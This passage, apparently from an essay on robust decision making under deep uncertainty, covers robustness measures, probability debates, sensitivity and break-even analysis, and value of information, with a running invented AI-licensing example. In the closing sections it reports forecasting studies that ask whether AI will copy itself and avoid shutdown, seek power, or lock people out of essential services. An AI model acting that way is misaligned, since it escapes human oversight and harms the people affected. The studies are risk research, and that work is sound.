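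| Share of scenarios with at least 80 points | 50% | 0% | Wait |

Raising the pass mark from 60 to 80 reverses the answer. Standard deviation has a different problem, which is that it treats unexpectedly good and bad results alike. It also ignores how high the scores are, so a useless policy that scored 10 in every scenario would get the best possible standard deviation, zero.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics* (2018), studied 11 measures and found that each makes up to three choices:

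- what to count: the scores themselves, regrets, or whether the option meets a standard;
- which futures to use: all of them, only the worst, or some selection;
- how to combine the results, for example by taking their average or measuring how much they vary.

Minimax regret judges each option only by its largest regret in any future, so it doesn't need to combine regrets from different futures. A similar measure ignores the worst tenth of futures and uses the largest regret among the rest. The two measures usually rank options the same way because they are calculated so similarly.

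Like the decision rules, measures of robustness tend to agree when one option is better in every future. McPhail and colleagues concluded that disagreement is most likely when the measures are calculated differently and the better option changes from one future to the next, as it does with Wait and Build capacity. Wait is better if progress stalls or slows, and Build capacity is better if it continues or accelerates. Three case studies supported the conclusion: Adelaide's water supply, the management of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on an imaginary river modeled on the Rhine.

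They also suggest using a pass mark for a requirement that a plan must meet, such as a city never running out of water, and regret for people who worry about paying for something they turn out not to need. If failure would be severe, they suggest a measure that concentrates on the worst futures. This advice helps, but a city's water managers could have all three concerns at once.

*How robust is a robust policy?* compared five measures of robustness in a study of European energy policy and recommends using more than one. It found that reporting a policy's average result separately from how much its results vary was especially informative, because a single number hides the trade-off between them. For the licensing decision, ministers would learn more from each option's average and worst scores than from a claim that one option is "robust".

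### Threats outside the model

Simulating a thousand futures won't expose a mistake that all of them share. In the Inland Empire model, the assumed cost of a shortage was what the agency would probably pay for extra imported water in a drought, about 2.5 times the usual price. That is reasonable if someone has water to sell. In a drought so severe that nobody did, the real cost could be far higher, and none of the runs would show it.

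Researchers can guard against some mistakes of this kind. An early RDM study compared carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures, using a model with 30 uncertain inputs. The team based its main conclusion, that combining the two was usually more robust than taxes alone, on only a few of those inputs. A computer search of the other inputs then found no future that would overturn the conclusion. This was a good test, but only within the limits of the model.

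Analysts can look for threats outside the model's limits by building a second model on different principles or by asking critics of the plan how it might fail. They can also compare the model with past events. A water agency has decades of measurements for this, but someone modeling AI policy has much less to check against.

Cost is another obstacle. Metropolitan could add RDM fairly easily because it had spent 25 years developing a model of its water system. One of its managers, Brandon Goshi, said starting from scratch would have taken a lot of money and labor. Stratus Consulting suggests that utilities can follow the basic principles without extensive modeling. A ministry could do this by listing a policy's main assumptions and asking what would happen if two or three of them failed together.

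The evidence that RDM leads to better results is thin. Researchers have tested how people understand and use its charts, in laboratories and with real planners. But a manager can find an analysis useful and still make a poor decision, and the benefits of a 35-year water plan take decades to appear. Even then, a wet decade could make a bad plan look good. A convincing test would have to compare many similar agencies, some using RDM and some using simpler methods, and track their costs and shortages for years. The Inland Empire study compared three methods within a single agency, with the same managers judging all of them. It gives good reason to believe that RDM can find weaknesses that simpler methods miss, but not that RDM gave the region more water or lower bills.

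## Is robustness an alternative to probability?

Advocates of robust methods argue that a government can choose well without deciding how likely each future is. Their argument has three premises:

1. Under deep uncertainty, the evidence does not justify any single set of probabilities.
2. Expected value needs a single set.
3. An option that does acceptably under every reasonable set doesn't need one.

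They conclude that a government should prefer such an option to the one with the highest expected value.

### Best guesses

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, object to the first premise. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain standards of consistency acts as if weighting outcomes by probabilities. So a minister whose choices meet those standards acts as if using probabilities, even when refusing to state any, and equal probabilities may do as well as others.

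Savage's theorem shows only that a consistent minister acts on some probabilities, not which ones the minister should use, so it doesn't support equal weights. Many people also break Savage's standards, as Ellsberg's urns illustrate.

On climate policy, the philosopher John Broome accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the probabilities, but says governments should make their best guess at them and maximize expected value. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad warn in *Tough enough?* (2022) that the best option under one guess may be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence also allows.

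In the invented licensing example, suppose the evidence is consistent with any chance of Accelerate from 10 to 60 percent, and the other three scenarios share the rest equally. A minister whose best guess is 25 percent would wait, because Wait has the highest average at that chance, 60. If the chance of Accelerate is 60 percent, Wait averages 34 and License averages 60.

A Bayesian can reply that a good best guess already takes the higher figures into account. A minister who thinks 10 and 60 percent are equally likely to be right should act on 35 percent, and would then license. But the minister would need to know how likely each figure is to be right, and if the evidence can't settle the chance of Accelerate, it probably can't settle that either. So the first premise is sound. People can always produce a best guess, but the evidence may support other guesses just as well.

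The second premise is too strong. Choosing by expected value requires only enough information to rank the options, and sometimes the same option has the highest expected value under every reasonable set of probabilities. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), climate economists most often deal with deep uncertainty by varying their models, scenarios or uncertain numbers and checking whether their conclusions hold.

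Robust methods can use probabilities in the same way. The early RDM study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies also mapped which policy was better at different probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad report that combining the two policies was better when there was a moderate or large chance that climate change would do great damage, and also a moderate or large chance that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about how technologies spread and get cheaper.

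### Hidden weights

The third premise is the weakest in practice, because analysts often measure robustness by counting the futures in which a plan works. This count treats every sampled future as equally important. The operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged in 1972 that their measure of robustness gives the same answer as Laplace's rule if every acceptable result scores 1 and every other result scores 0.

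The range of futures tested also affects the number of failures. Analysts tested the invented standby law in 1,000 futures where officials had between 0 and 20 months' warning of a dangerous AI system, and it failed in 200. If they had allowed for up to 40 months' warning, an evenly spread sample would have contained half as many futures with 20 months or less. Assuming the law never fails with more than 20 months' warning, its failure rate would drop from 20 percent to 10, although the law would be no better.

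Analysts must also decide which futures to leave out. RAND calls a future plausible if no available information refutes it. Applying this test can require judgments about what is probable, not only about what is possible, because one of RAND's examples of such information is that economic growth is unlikely to average more than 4 percent a year over the whole century.

RAND advises analysts to include doubtful futures, because they can later examine any that turn out to matter. This is good advice for finding ways a plan could fail. But if analysts then count successes and failures, each doubtful future gets as much weight as a likely one.

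Quinn and colleagues investigated such hidden assumptions in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* They modeled droughts in the Upper Colorado River Basin, where hundreds of people and organizations hold rights to limited water. They built three sets of futures based on the recent past, climate projections, and reconstructions of the distant past, and a fourth with a range wide enough to cover the other three. The most robust users and the most important conditions differed between sets. Eos reports that the team recommends planning with several competing hypotheses, since nobody can know which set is most plausible.

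The choice of scenarios doesn't always change the decision. *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020) tested pollution limits for an imaginary town beside a lake. Different sets of scenarios greatly changed how robust each limit appeared, but had little effect on their ranking. The paper also describes an airport study in which a fixed plan ranked higher across a narrow range of future demand and an adaptive plan ranked higher across a wide one.

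Preparing a plan for the wrong futures can make it less robust. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an example with uncertain demand, in which a decision designed to withstand one set of errors was less robust to another set than an ordinary decision.

Defenders of robustness have good replies. Analysts can report their weights and vary them, or replace single probabilities with sets of probabilities. RAND recommends asking how different the probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. And a range requires less knowledge than a full probability distribution, because people need to judge only its endpoints. This last reply works when the result doesn't depend on how densely analysts sample different parts of the range, as when a plan succeeds everywhere in it, but a percentage of successes does depend on that.

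Planners can sometimes greatly reduce the number of probabilities they need. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) describes a simplified study of Boston's reservoirs. The analysts wanted at least a 95 percent chance of fully meeting demand in any year. They used a model to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the existing reservoirs would fall short. Climate scientists then had to estimate only the chance that the climate would be too dry, not the chance of each possible climate.

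The disadvantage is that "too dry" covers both a 90 percent and a 30 percent chance of meeting demand. The city can learn how likely its reservoirs are to fall short, but it needs more detail to decide how much to spend on new ones.

### A committee of probabilities

Some advocates want robustness to replace expected value altogether. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose robust satisficing, which means deciding what result would be good enough and then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad cautiously defend this rule.

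A comparison from the philosophical literature treats each set of probabilities that the evidence allows as a member of a committee. In the licensing example, there is one member for every chance of Accelerate from 10 to 60 percent. A rule that picks the option with the best worst-case average uses only the most pessimistic member's view. All three options would be permitted if at least one member had to think an option best, but none would be if the committee had to be unanimous. Robust satisficing considers how much of the committee finds each option good enough.

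To do so, it has to measure parts of the committee. If members with figures between 10 and 20 percent count as much as those with figures between 50 and 60, the government seems to be treating every figure in the range as equally likely to be right. Savage objected that such probabilities about probabilities reduce to a single number, here 35 percent, which is the kind of estimate the government wanted to avoid.

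Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the share of a committee holding an opinion need not be a probability. Probabilities apply to a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, but a committee may have no correct member. If the evidence is vague, the right opinion may be the full range of its members' opinions. The share holding each opinion is then more like a vote count. If 60 of 100 legislators support a bill, that doesn't mean anything has a 60 percent chance of being true.

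Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure the reply succeeds. Advocates of robust methods often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct set exists. Most RDM studies also count futures instead of sets of probabilities. Exactly one future will happen, so Mogensen and Thorstad rightly find the objection harder to evade in those studies. Analysts who rank plans by the number of futures in which each plan succeeds are giving those futures equal weight, and should say so.

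### Why settle for good enough

Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why someone who wants a robust option should settle for one that is merely good enough. In the 1960s Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of possible probability assignments. This rule also favors robust options, but it selects the best option instead of an acceptable one.

They answer with an argument from voting theory. Starr's rule resembles an ordinary election, in which each voter picks one candidate. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If two versions of the mix are on the ballot and split its supporters evenly, the tax alone wins with 40 percent against 30 for each mix. Under approval voting, people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Most supporters of one version of the mix would approve of the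 other too, so a mix would win.

The same thing can happen with licensing. Suppose someone proposes a stricter law that scores 4 points less than License now in Stall, Slow and Continue, and 5 points more in Accelerate. For each option, the table shows the share of the range from 10 to 60 percent in which it is best, and the share in which it averages at least 50.

| Option | Best, without the stricter law | Best, with the stricter law | Averages at least 50 |
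|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wait | 37% | 37% | 57% |
| License now | 55% | 24% | 100% |
| Build capacity | 7% | 7% | 76% |
| Stricter licensing | not on the list | 31% | 99% |

Under Starr's rule, adding a second form of licensing makes Wait win. With a standard of 50, License now wins whether or not the stricter law is on the list.

This protection requires a fixed standard. RDM usually judges options by regret, and adding an option can change the regret of the others. RAND defends regret on the grounds that officials don't want their choices to look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that adding an option shouldn't change how the others rank.

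They add that regret is a poor way to recognize a catastrophe. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable, people would call it a catastrophe even if no policy could have prevented it. Yet regret would be zero, because every policy would have done equally badly.

The voting argument shows that robust satisficing has an advantage over Starr's rule, but not that it is the best rule. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this the strongest obstacle to their defense, since other voting methods don't need a pass mark and may work better. A pass mark also ignores how far an average falls above or below it. With a standard of 50, an average of 51 counts the same as 90, and 49 counts the same as zero.

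Planners can instead look for the best option with robustness as one of their aims. Helgeson describes a study of four reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, where managers want electricity, water for farms and flood protection for Hanoi. The researchers ran each operating plan through 1,000 simulations and scored it by its tenth-worst result for each aim. They kept every plan that no other plan beat on all three. Managers could then choose among these plans without first deciding what result was good enough.

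*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) treats the amount of robustness as a choice. It compares rules that guard against a mistaken model to different degrees, including one that doesn't guard against it at all, to see which performs best. For most policy choices, this is more sensible than setting a fixed standard that a policy must meet, because planners can see what they give up for extra protection. A fixed standard is better when it matches a real threshold, such as the height at which a river floods a city.

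### Methods for setting up a decision

Helgeson argues that robust methods are mainly useful before the final choice. Somebody has to list the options and divide the future into scenarios before drawing up a payoff table. Decision theory offers little advice on either step, though these steps may be the hardest part of a deeply uncertain problem. Robust methods help with both. The standby licensing law, for example, is more valuable to the government than a perfect rule for choosing among the original three options.

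On this view, a government could use RDM to build the table and expected value to choose from it. But the way planners set up the decision can favor one option. In the Boston study, the line between "too dry" and "wet enough" marks where the existing reservoirs fail, which may be the wrong place to separate the scenarios when judging a new reservoir. Planners can redraw the scenarios around each serious option, though they may then have several tables and no single answer.

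*General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* defends robust methods as practical shortcuts. Even if the right choice is always the one with the highest expected value, calculating expected values may not be the best way to find it. A full model with reliable probabilities could cost more than most institutions can afford, and many consultants would refuse to build one. This is a good reason to use robust methods, but it leaves expected value as the standard for judging them.

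### The price of robustness

Robust options are not always cautious. The same paper describes London's plans to strengthen the walls along the Thames for the next century. Building them too low could let historic districts flood, while building them too high would waste billions of pounds. A measure based on regret counts both as mistakes, whereas a fixed standard for flood safety alone would favor the highest wall.

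Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow from them. An option can be acceptable everywhere and still be much worse than another in most futures. The price of robustness is the expected value that a government gives up by insisting on acceptable results everywhere. In the licensing example, only License now scores at least 45 in every scenario. Its price depends on the probabilities:

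| Chances from Stall to Accelerate | Highest average | Average for License now | Price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent | 78 (Wait) | 50.5 | 27.5 |
| 25 percent each | 60 (Wait) | 55 | 5 |
| 10, 10, 40 and 40 percent | 59.5 (License now) | 59.5 | 0 |

Giving up five points may be reasonable to avoid a score of 5 in Accelerate. Ministers who expect slow progress would be giving up far more, and could reasonably question whether the protection is worth it.

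Requiring an acceptable result in every scenario sometimes clearly sacrifices too much. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a health ministry can fund either a proven screening program that scores 50 in all four scenarios or medical research that scores 90 in three and 30 in the fourth. A minimum score of 45 in every scenario rules out the research, even though it averages 75 with equal weights. The screening program has the higher average only if the bad scenario is more than two-thirds likely, and the ministry doesn't need exact probabilities to conclude that it is less likely than that. If 30 means only that some research money produced little, the ministry should fund the research.

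RAND accepts that robustness doesn't suit everyone. An entrepreneur may care most about the few futures with huge gains, and count a safe but ordinary result as failure. Public research funders can reason similarly when they support many separate projects, because a few large successes can make up for the rest.

As with maximin, accepting a lower average score is easier to justify when a failure would be permanent, especially if people can't agree on how to score that failure. It can also be justified when a policy needs support from people who expect different futures. A law that half the advisers consider disastrous may not survive the next election, even if its average score is very high.

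## Finding the events that would change the choice

Ministers may never agree on how likely each scenario is, but they can find out which of their disagreements affect the decision.

### What changes the result and what changes the choice

Suppose the government in the invented example learns that AI progress will either stall or slow, but not which. Waiting is the best option in both scenarios, so the government would waste money on research to find out which one will happen, even though the country would do better in Stall, where waiting scores 95, than in Slow, where it scores 85.

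A much smaller doubt can matter more. With equal weights, Build capacity would move ahead of Wait if its score in Accelerate were six points higher.

An event is decisive if the best option depends on whether it happens. To find such events, officials can go through the questions they are unsure about and ask what they would do differently if they knew the answer to each.

### Changing one input at a time

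Sensitivity analysis examines how a model's results depend on its inputs. According to *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, the most popular method is to vary one input at a time while keeping the others fixed. Analysts then rank the inputs by how much each one changes the result.

The method takes little work and is easy to explain. The *Report of the WHO technical consultation* on preventing respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infection in infants, describes its use in studies of whether prevention is worth the cost in poorer countries. In those studies, rates of illness, hospitalization and death most influenced the results.

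But the method misses cases where two changes matter only in combination. Suppose the government's best guess is that Accelerate has a 20 percent chance, that the other scenarios share the rest equally, and that Build capacity would score 30 under Accelerate. It thinks the chance could be as high as 26 percent and the score as high as 40.

| Chance of Accelerate | Build capacity scores 30 there | Build capacity scores 40 there |
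|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | Wait leads by 3 | Wait leads by 1 |
| 26 percent | Wait leads by 0.9 | Build capacity leads by 1.7 |

An analyst who changed either number alone would report that waiting was the safe choice. The Inland Empire water plan had a similar weakness, since it generally became too expensive only when three things went wrong together.

Changing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli (2016) calculates that with ten inputs, this method leaves 99.75 percent of them unexplored. With two inputs, the possible combinations fill a square, and the method never leaves the circle that just fits inside it, which covers 79 percent of the square. With three inputs, a sphere covers 52 percent of a cube, and with ten, the equivalent shape covers 0.25 percent of the possible combinations.

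Many researchers use the method anyway. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017) covers 18 papers in economics and finance. Eight varied one input at a time, and only five varied all inputs together. At least 16 of the 18 used nonlinear models, in which interactions between inputs are a particular concern.

Variance-based analysis, which builds on work by the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol, varies all the inputs together. Variance measures how widely the results spread. The method gives two numbers for each input:

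first-order index = share of the variance that disappears, on average, once analysts know that input

total index = share of the variance that remains, on average, when analysts know every input except that one

For example, suppose a water agency runs short only if local rain and imported water both fail, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of failing. Rain and imports then each have a first-order index of one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction, so each has a total index of two thirds. When an input's total index is much larger than its first-order index, the input matters mainly in combination with others.

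This is a better guide to the result, but it requires a probability distribution for every input, which people may not have under deep uncertainty. It also doesn't show which inputs affect the choice. An input that raised or lowered every option's score by the same amount could have the largest index without ever changing the decision. Analysts can avoid this by studying the gap between two options' scores instead of the scores themselves, but even a large change in the gap matters only if it puts the other option ahead.

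### Break-even probabilities

The break-even probability of a scenario is the probability at which the preferred option changes. Let *p* be the chance of Accelerate, and let the other three scenarios share the rest equally. The average scores are then:

- Wait: 78.3 − 73.3*p*
- License now: 51.7 + 13.3*p*
- Build capacity: 68.3 − 38.3*p*

Wait and Build capacity tie when 10 = 35*p*, so *p* is about 0.286. Build capacity and License now tie when 16.7 = 51.7*p*, so *p* is about 0.323. The government should therefore wait if the chance of Accelerate is below 28.6 percent, build capacity if it is between 28.6 and 32.3 percent, and license if it is higher.

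Raising the probability from 25 to 33 percent therefore moves the choice through all three options. No forecaster can estimate the speed of AI progress that precisely. The AI Futures Project's estimate of the chance of superhuman AI before 2028 spanned 30 percentage points.

Small errors in the estimated chance matter little near a break-even point, because the options there are nearly equal. At 30 percent, all three averages lie within 1.2 points of one another, so choosing the wrong option loses at most 1.2 points on average. Larger errors matter more. If the government waits because it believes the chance is 25 percent, when a sound estimate would have been 50 percent, it gives up almost 17 points.

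Break-even points also depend on how the other scenarios share the remaining probability:

| Ratio of Stall to Slow to Continue | Wait is best below | License now is best above |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4 : 4 : 1 | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| 1 : 2 : 3 | 18.9% | 25.0% |

If Stall and Slow are the main alternatives to Accelerate, waiting is more attractive and the government needs stronger evidence of danger before it licenses. A single break-even figure can therefore mislead ministers who disagree about the slower futures, so they should calculate one for each view that someone seriously holds.

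A better option can make the exact probability less important. When the other scenarios are equally likely, the standby licensing law combined with added capacity averages 65 − 15*p*, where *p* is the chance of Accelerate. That is the highest average of any option when *p* is between about 23 and 47 percent. Ministers who put the chance at 25 and 33 percent should therefore both choose this combination, and would only need to know whether the chance was outside that range.

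### How likely must a disaster be?

Break-even analysis is most useful when experts can't agree on a probability but can judge whether it is above a certain figure. *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions* (Lempert, Sriver and Keller, 2012) applied it to the Port of Los Angeles, which was considering whether to strengthen its container terminals against an extreme rise in sea level.

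High-voltage cables ran beneath the terminals, 9.2 feet above the average sea level, and the sea had not flooded a terminal in decades. The port would consider strengthening a terminal only during a major upgrade, when it would be cheapest. If the port skipped this work and flooding later became too frequent, it would have to replace the terminal early. The researchers estimated the loss as follows:

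loss = cost of an upgrade × share of the terminal's life remaining × discount for the delay

Suppose a terminal that should last 60 years starts to flood too often after 40, and the port loses a third of the terminal's value. At the study's discount rate of 5 percent a year, that loss equals about 4.5 percent of the upgrade cost today. Strengthening the terminal for 1 percent of the upgrade cost would have been worthwhile.

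The researchers tested that price in 500 futures, and the work paid for itself in 173 of them. They then used scenario discovery to find what those futures had in common. Three conditions stood out:

- the sea soon began to rise much faster;
- the terminal lasted more than 50 years;
- storms and other short-term changes pushed the sea further above its average level than they do now.

Strengthening was worth its cost in 109 of the 113 futures that met all three conditions. The researchers calculated that the port should do the work if the three conditions had at least a 7 percent chance of occurring together. This threshold is low because the average gain when all three conditions held was about 13 times the average loss when they didn't.

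Lempert and colleagues then compared 7 percent with the scientific evidence. In two sets of sea-level projections, the chance of a fast enough rise was about 14 and 16 percent. For all three conditions together to reach 7 percent, the other two would each need a chance of about 67 percent. That seemed too high, because the port had no experience of terminals lasting so long and the required increase in short-term changes was at the top of the range in published studies. They concluded that the port could reasonably skip the work.

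The 1 percent price was also hypothetical. The port estimated about 25 percent of the upgrade cost. At that price, only one of the four facilities in the study, a crossing about three feet lower than the cables, deserved serious consideration. The other three would have deserved it only if the port could do the work for between a fifth and a 250th of its estimate.

Nobody knew how much flooding would force the port to replace a terminal, so the researchers tried thresholds from a 5 to a 50 percent chance of flooding each year. The choice hardly depended on the threshold, so the port didn't need to spend money finding it out.

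The 7 percent figure depends on an implicit weighting, because the researchers treated all the futures that met the three conditions as equally likely when they calculated average gains. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues point out in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (2018) that if the futures with the largest gains are less likely than the rest, the true threshold is higher, which would strengthen the case against the work.

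A conventional analysis, with a probability for nearly every uncertainty, led to the same advice. Even for a terminal that lasted 100 years, the chance that strengthening would pay was at most 16 percent. Both analyses used the same simple model of the port's costs, so their agreement doesn't show that the model was right. The break-even analysis made it much easier to see which scientific judgments the advice depended on.

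### What a fact is worth

A break-even point shows where the choice changes, but not how much the government would gain by learning the truth before choosing. That gain is the value of information:

value of a fact = average score if the government learns the fact before choosing − average score of the best option now

With equal weights, waiting has the highest average score, at 60. If the government could learn in advance which scenario would occur, it would wait in Stall or Slow, license in Accelerate, and either license or build capacity in Continue. Its average would then be (95 + 85 + 60 + 65) ÷ 4, or 76.25. Knowing the scenario would therefore raise the average by 16.25 points.

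The government could also learn only whether one particular scenario will occur:

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Value |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Will progress accelerate? | License, and gain 60 | Wait as planned | 15 |
| Will progress stall? | Wait as planned | License, and gain 10 | 7.5 |
| Will progress slow? | Wait as planned | License, and gain 5 | 3.75 |
| Will progress continue? | License or build capacity, and gain 5 | Wait as planned | 1.25 |

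Each value is the gain multiplied by the chance of the answer that produces it. For example, Accelerate has a one-in-four chance of happening, and licensing scores 60 points more than waiting in that scenario, so the answer is worth 15 points. The four values add up to more than 16.25 because the answers overlap.

Any of these answers could change the government's choice, so all four scenarios are decisive. But learning whether Accelerate will happen provides 92 percent of the value of knowing which scenario will happen. A government that can fund only one research program should use it to look for signs of acceleration, and could largely ignore the difference between Slow and Continue.

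These values depend on probabilities that nobody trusts, but the ranking of the questions may hold even if the probabilities change. The advisers who gave the four scenarios chances of 40, 40, 10 and 10 percent disagree completely about what to do with those who gave 10, 10, 40 and 40. Yet Accelerate is the most valuable question for both groups, worth 6 points to the first and 6.5 to the second, so they could agree on what to investigate before they agree on a policy.

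Medical researchers use the same calculation to decide which studies deserve funding. *Intensive Case Finding and Isoniazid Preventative Therapy in HIV Infected Individuals* explains that more information has a cost and is valuable only if it changes the best decision.

*Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging*, a study of lung cancer, applies both methods to choosing tests for patients. Knowing almost any number in the model exactly would have improved the expected result by less than 0.01. The exception was how reliably a type of ultrasound found no spread in patients whose cancer had not spread and whose earlier scan had also found none. This number was also among the closest to a point where the best sequence of tests would change, so here both methods identified the same thing to study.

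For AI, 15 points is an upper limit because it applies only if the government gets a perfectly reliable answer early enough to act on it. Real warning signs are imperfect and sometimes late.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

Nobody has a reliable payoff table for the largest risks from AI, so researchers can't calculate which facts are most worth learning. They can instead ask people what would change their forecasts, as McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did at the Forecasting Research Institute in *Conditional Trees*. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events that shows how much each would raise or lower the chance of a final outcome.

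They chose the outcome that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees estimated the chance of extinction, then named events they considered at least 10 percent likely that would greatly change their estimate. They usually did this for three successive dates.

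The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, most with precise criteria for resolving them. For example, one interviewee worried that AI systems would take away people's control over their own lives, so the team asked whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would do any of several things, such as keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

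Eight superforecasters gave quick judgments on the questions, at about a minute each, to help shorten the list. They then spent longer on the 13 that remained, estimating how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The researchers calculated a score from these answers:

score = expected reduction in uncertainty about extinction ÷ current uncertainty about extinction

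The study measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when a person is certain and highest when they put the chance at 50 percent. A question scores 0 percent if neither answer would change the person's forecast, and 100 percent if either answer would make them certain.

One forecaster gave the lockout event only a 0.5 percent chance, but said it would raise the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. Half of this forecaster's estimated extinction risk therefore came from futures in which the event occurred. If it didn't occur, the estimate would fall to about 0.05 percent. The question scored 25 percent for this forecaster and an average of about 0.5 percent for the other seven.

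The researchers compared their questions with ten popular ones about AI from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. These were the leading questions from each group:

| Question | Origin | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| Will AI unintentionally kill over a million people by 2050, with no effective response? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems lock many people out of voting, money or other essentials by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
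| Will revenue from deep learning, the main technique behind modern AI, double every two years before 2030? | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Will OpenAI announce by mid-2027 that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence? | Website | 0.28% |
| Will an AI pass the Turing test in a well-known bet by 2030? | Website | 0.27% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

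The comparison was somewhat biased toward the interview questions, because website users had not picked their questions to learn about extinction, and the eight people who scored the interview questions had also helped to select them. The sample was also too small to show which question was best. The top score, like the 3.55 percent for the lockout question, depended heavily on one person's strong opinion. The study gives fair evidence that asking people directly which events would be decisive works better than using popular questions, but even the best question would leave almost 94 percent of the uncertainty in place.

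### Skeptics and the concerned

Eleven experts who were worried about AI also rated some of the questions. On average, they put the chance of extinction at about 17 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for the superforecasters. The most informative question for them was whether the world would still lack a highly capable, aligned AI system in 2070, where "aligned" means that it reliably does what people intend. The question scored 14.71 percent with the experts and 0.37 percent with the superforecasters.

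For the experts, questions about 2050 to 2070 scored 5.9 percent on average, compared with 0.63 percent for questions about 2030. The answers these experts would learn most from therefore come decades too late for a government that must choose soon.

The Forecasting Research Institute examined this disagreement more directly in another study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 11 people who were skeptical of the danger and 11 who were concerned about it. For eight weeks in 2023, they read, debated and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the debate.

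The groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in aligning AI, and the skeptics from the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The skeptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real evidence of danger.

One of the strongest questions for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the sides, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. Much of the disagreement concerned later events. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. A government therefore probably can't rely on a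 single test result to bring these groups into agreement.

The same kind of event can push forecasts in opposite directions. Experts in the conditional trees study thought extinction would be more likely if AI systems locked people out of essential services. But the concerned participants in the other study said a series of AI accidents that killed many people or did great damage would lower their estimates. Discussing the results, Forecasting Research Institute researchers suggested that people might react strongly to deaths but not to a lockout. They also noted that only four to six experts had answered each question, so the difference could be chance.

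The researchers posted several of the interview questions on public forecasting websites, where more people can answer them. They also proposed asking participants for new forecasts once the 2030 answers are known. That would be a valuable test, because people may not change their minds as much as they predict. Two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between summer 2023 and spring 2024, years before any of those answers were due.

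The institute's later LEAP forecasts describe possible consequences of slow or rapid AI progress, but a government still has to work out how its own policies would change them.

### Informative questions that change nothing

The answer to a question can reveal a lot about the danger from AI and still not help in choosing a policy. The adviser who gives the scenarios chances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent favors License now as a result. Suppose a new safety test will either raise the chance of Accelerate to 50 percent or lower it to 30 percent, with the other scenarios keeping their relative proportions. Forecasters would find the result very informative, but License now has the highest average in both cases, so the adviser would choose it either way.

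Now suppose the adviser isn't sure whether licensing would drive developers abroad. License now will score 40 in Accelerate if they leave and 90 if they stay. The adviser considers these equally likely, so the table shows the average, 65. Finding out whether they would leave wouldn't help the adviser predict how fast AI will progress. But if they were going to leave, the government should build capacity instead, which would gain it 3 points. Because there is an even chance of this, finding out is worth 1.5 points.

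The institute's questions were about extinction, so the answers were bound to be mostly facts of the first kind. Some of the most informative events would also be disasters. A government that waited until AI had killed a million people would learn a lot about the risk, but would have failed to prevent one of the outcomes it most wanted to avoid.

Interviewers could adapt the method by asking ministers which events would change their vote on licensing, instead of which would change their estimate of the danger. A minister who can't name any has already decided, and more forecasts won't help. If ministers on both sides name the same event, they can agree now on how to watch for it and what to do if it happens.

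## Signposts, triggers and plans that adapt

Ministers who agree that an event would change their votes on licensing still have to notice it in time. They need a signpost, which is an observable indicator chosen in advance, and a trigger, which is the value at which a prepared action starts. For example, a city might watch its demand for water and start work on a new reservoir once demand reaches 90 percent of supply.

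### Starting from the plan's assumptions

Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe a method that RAND developed for the US Army as the Cold War ended. Army planners had been extending current trends into a single likely future. The new method begins with an existing plan instead, because planners can find out what a plan assumes even if they can't predict the future. It has five steps:

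1. List the important assumptions behind the plan.
2. Find the ones that a plausible event could break within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts that would show those assumptions weakening.
4. Define shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, or to fail if that would be better.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

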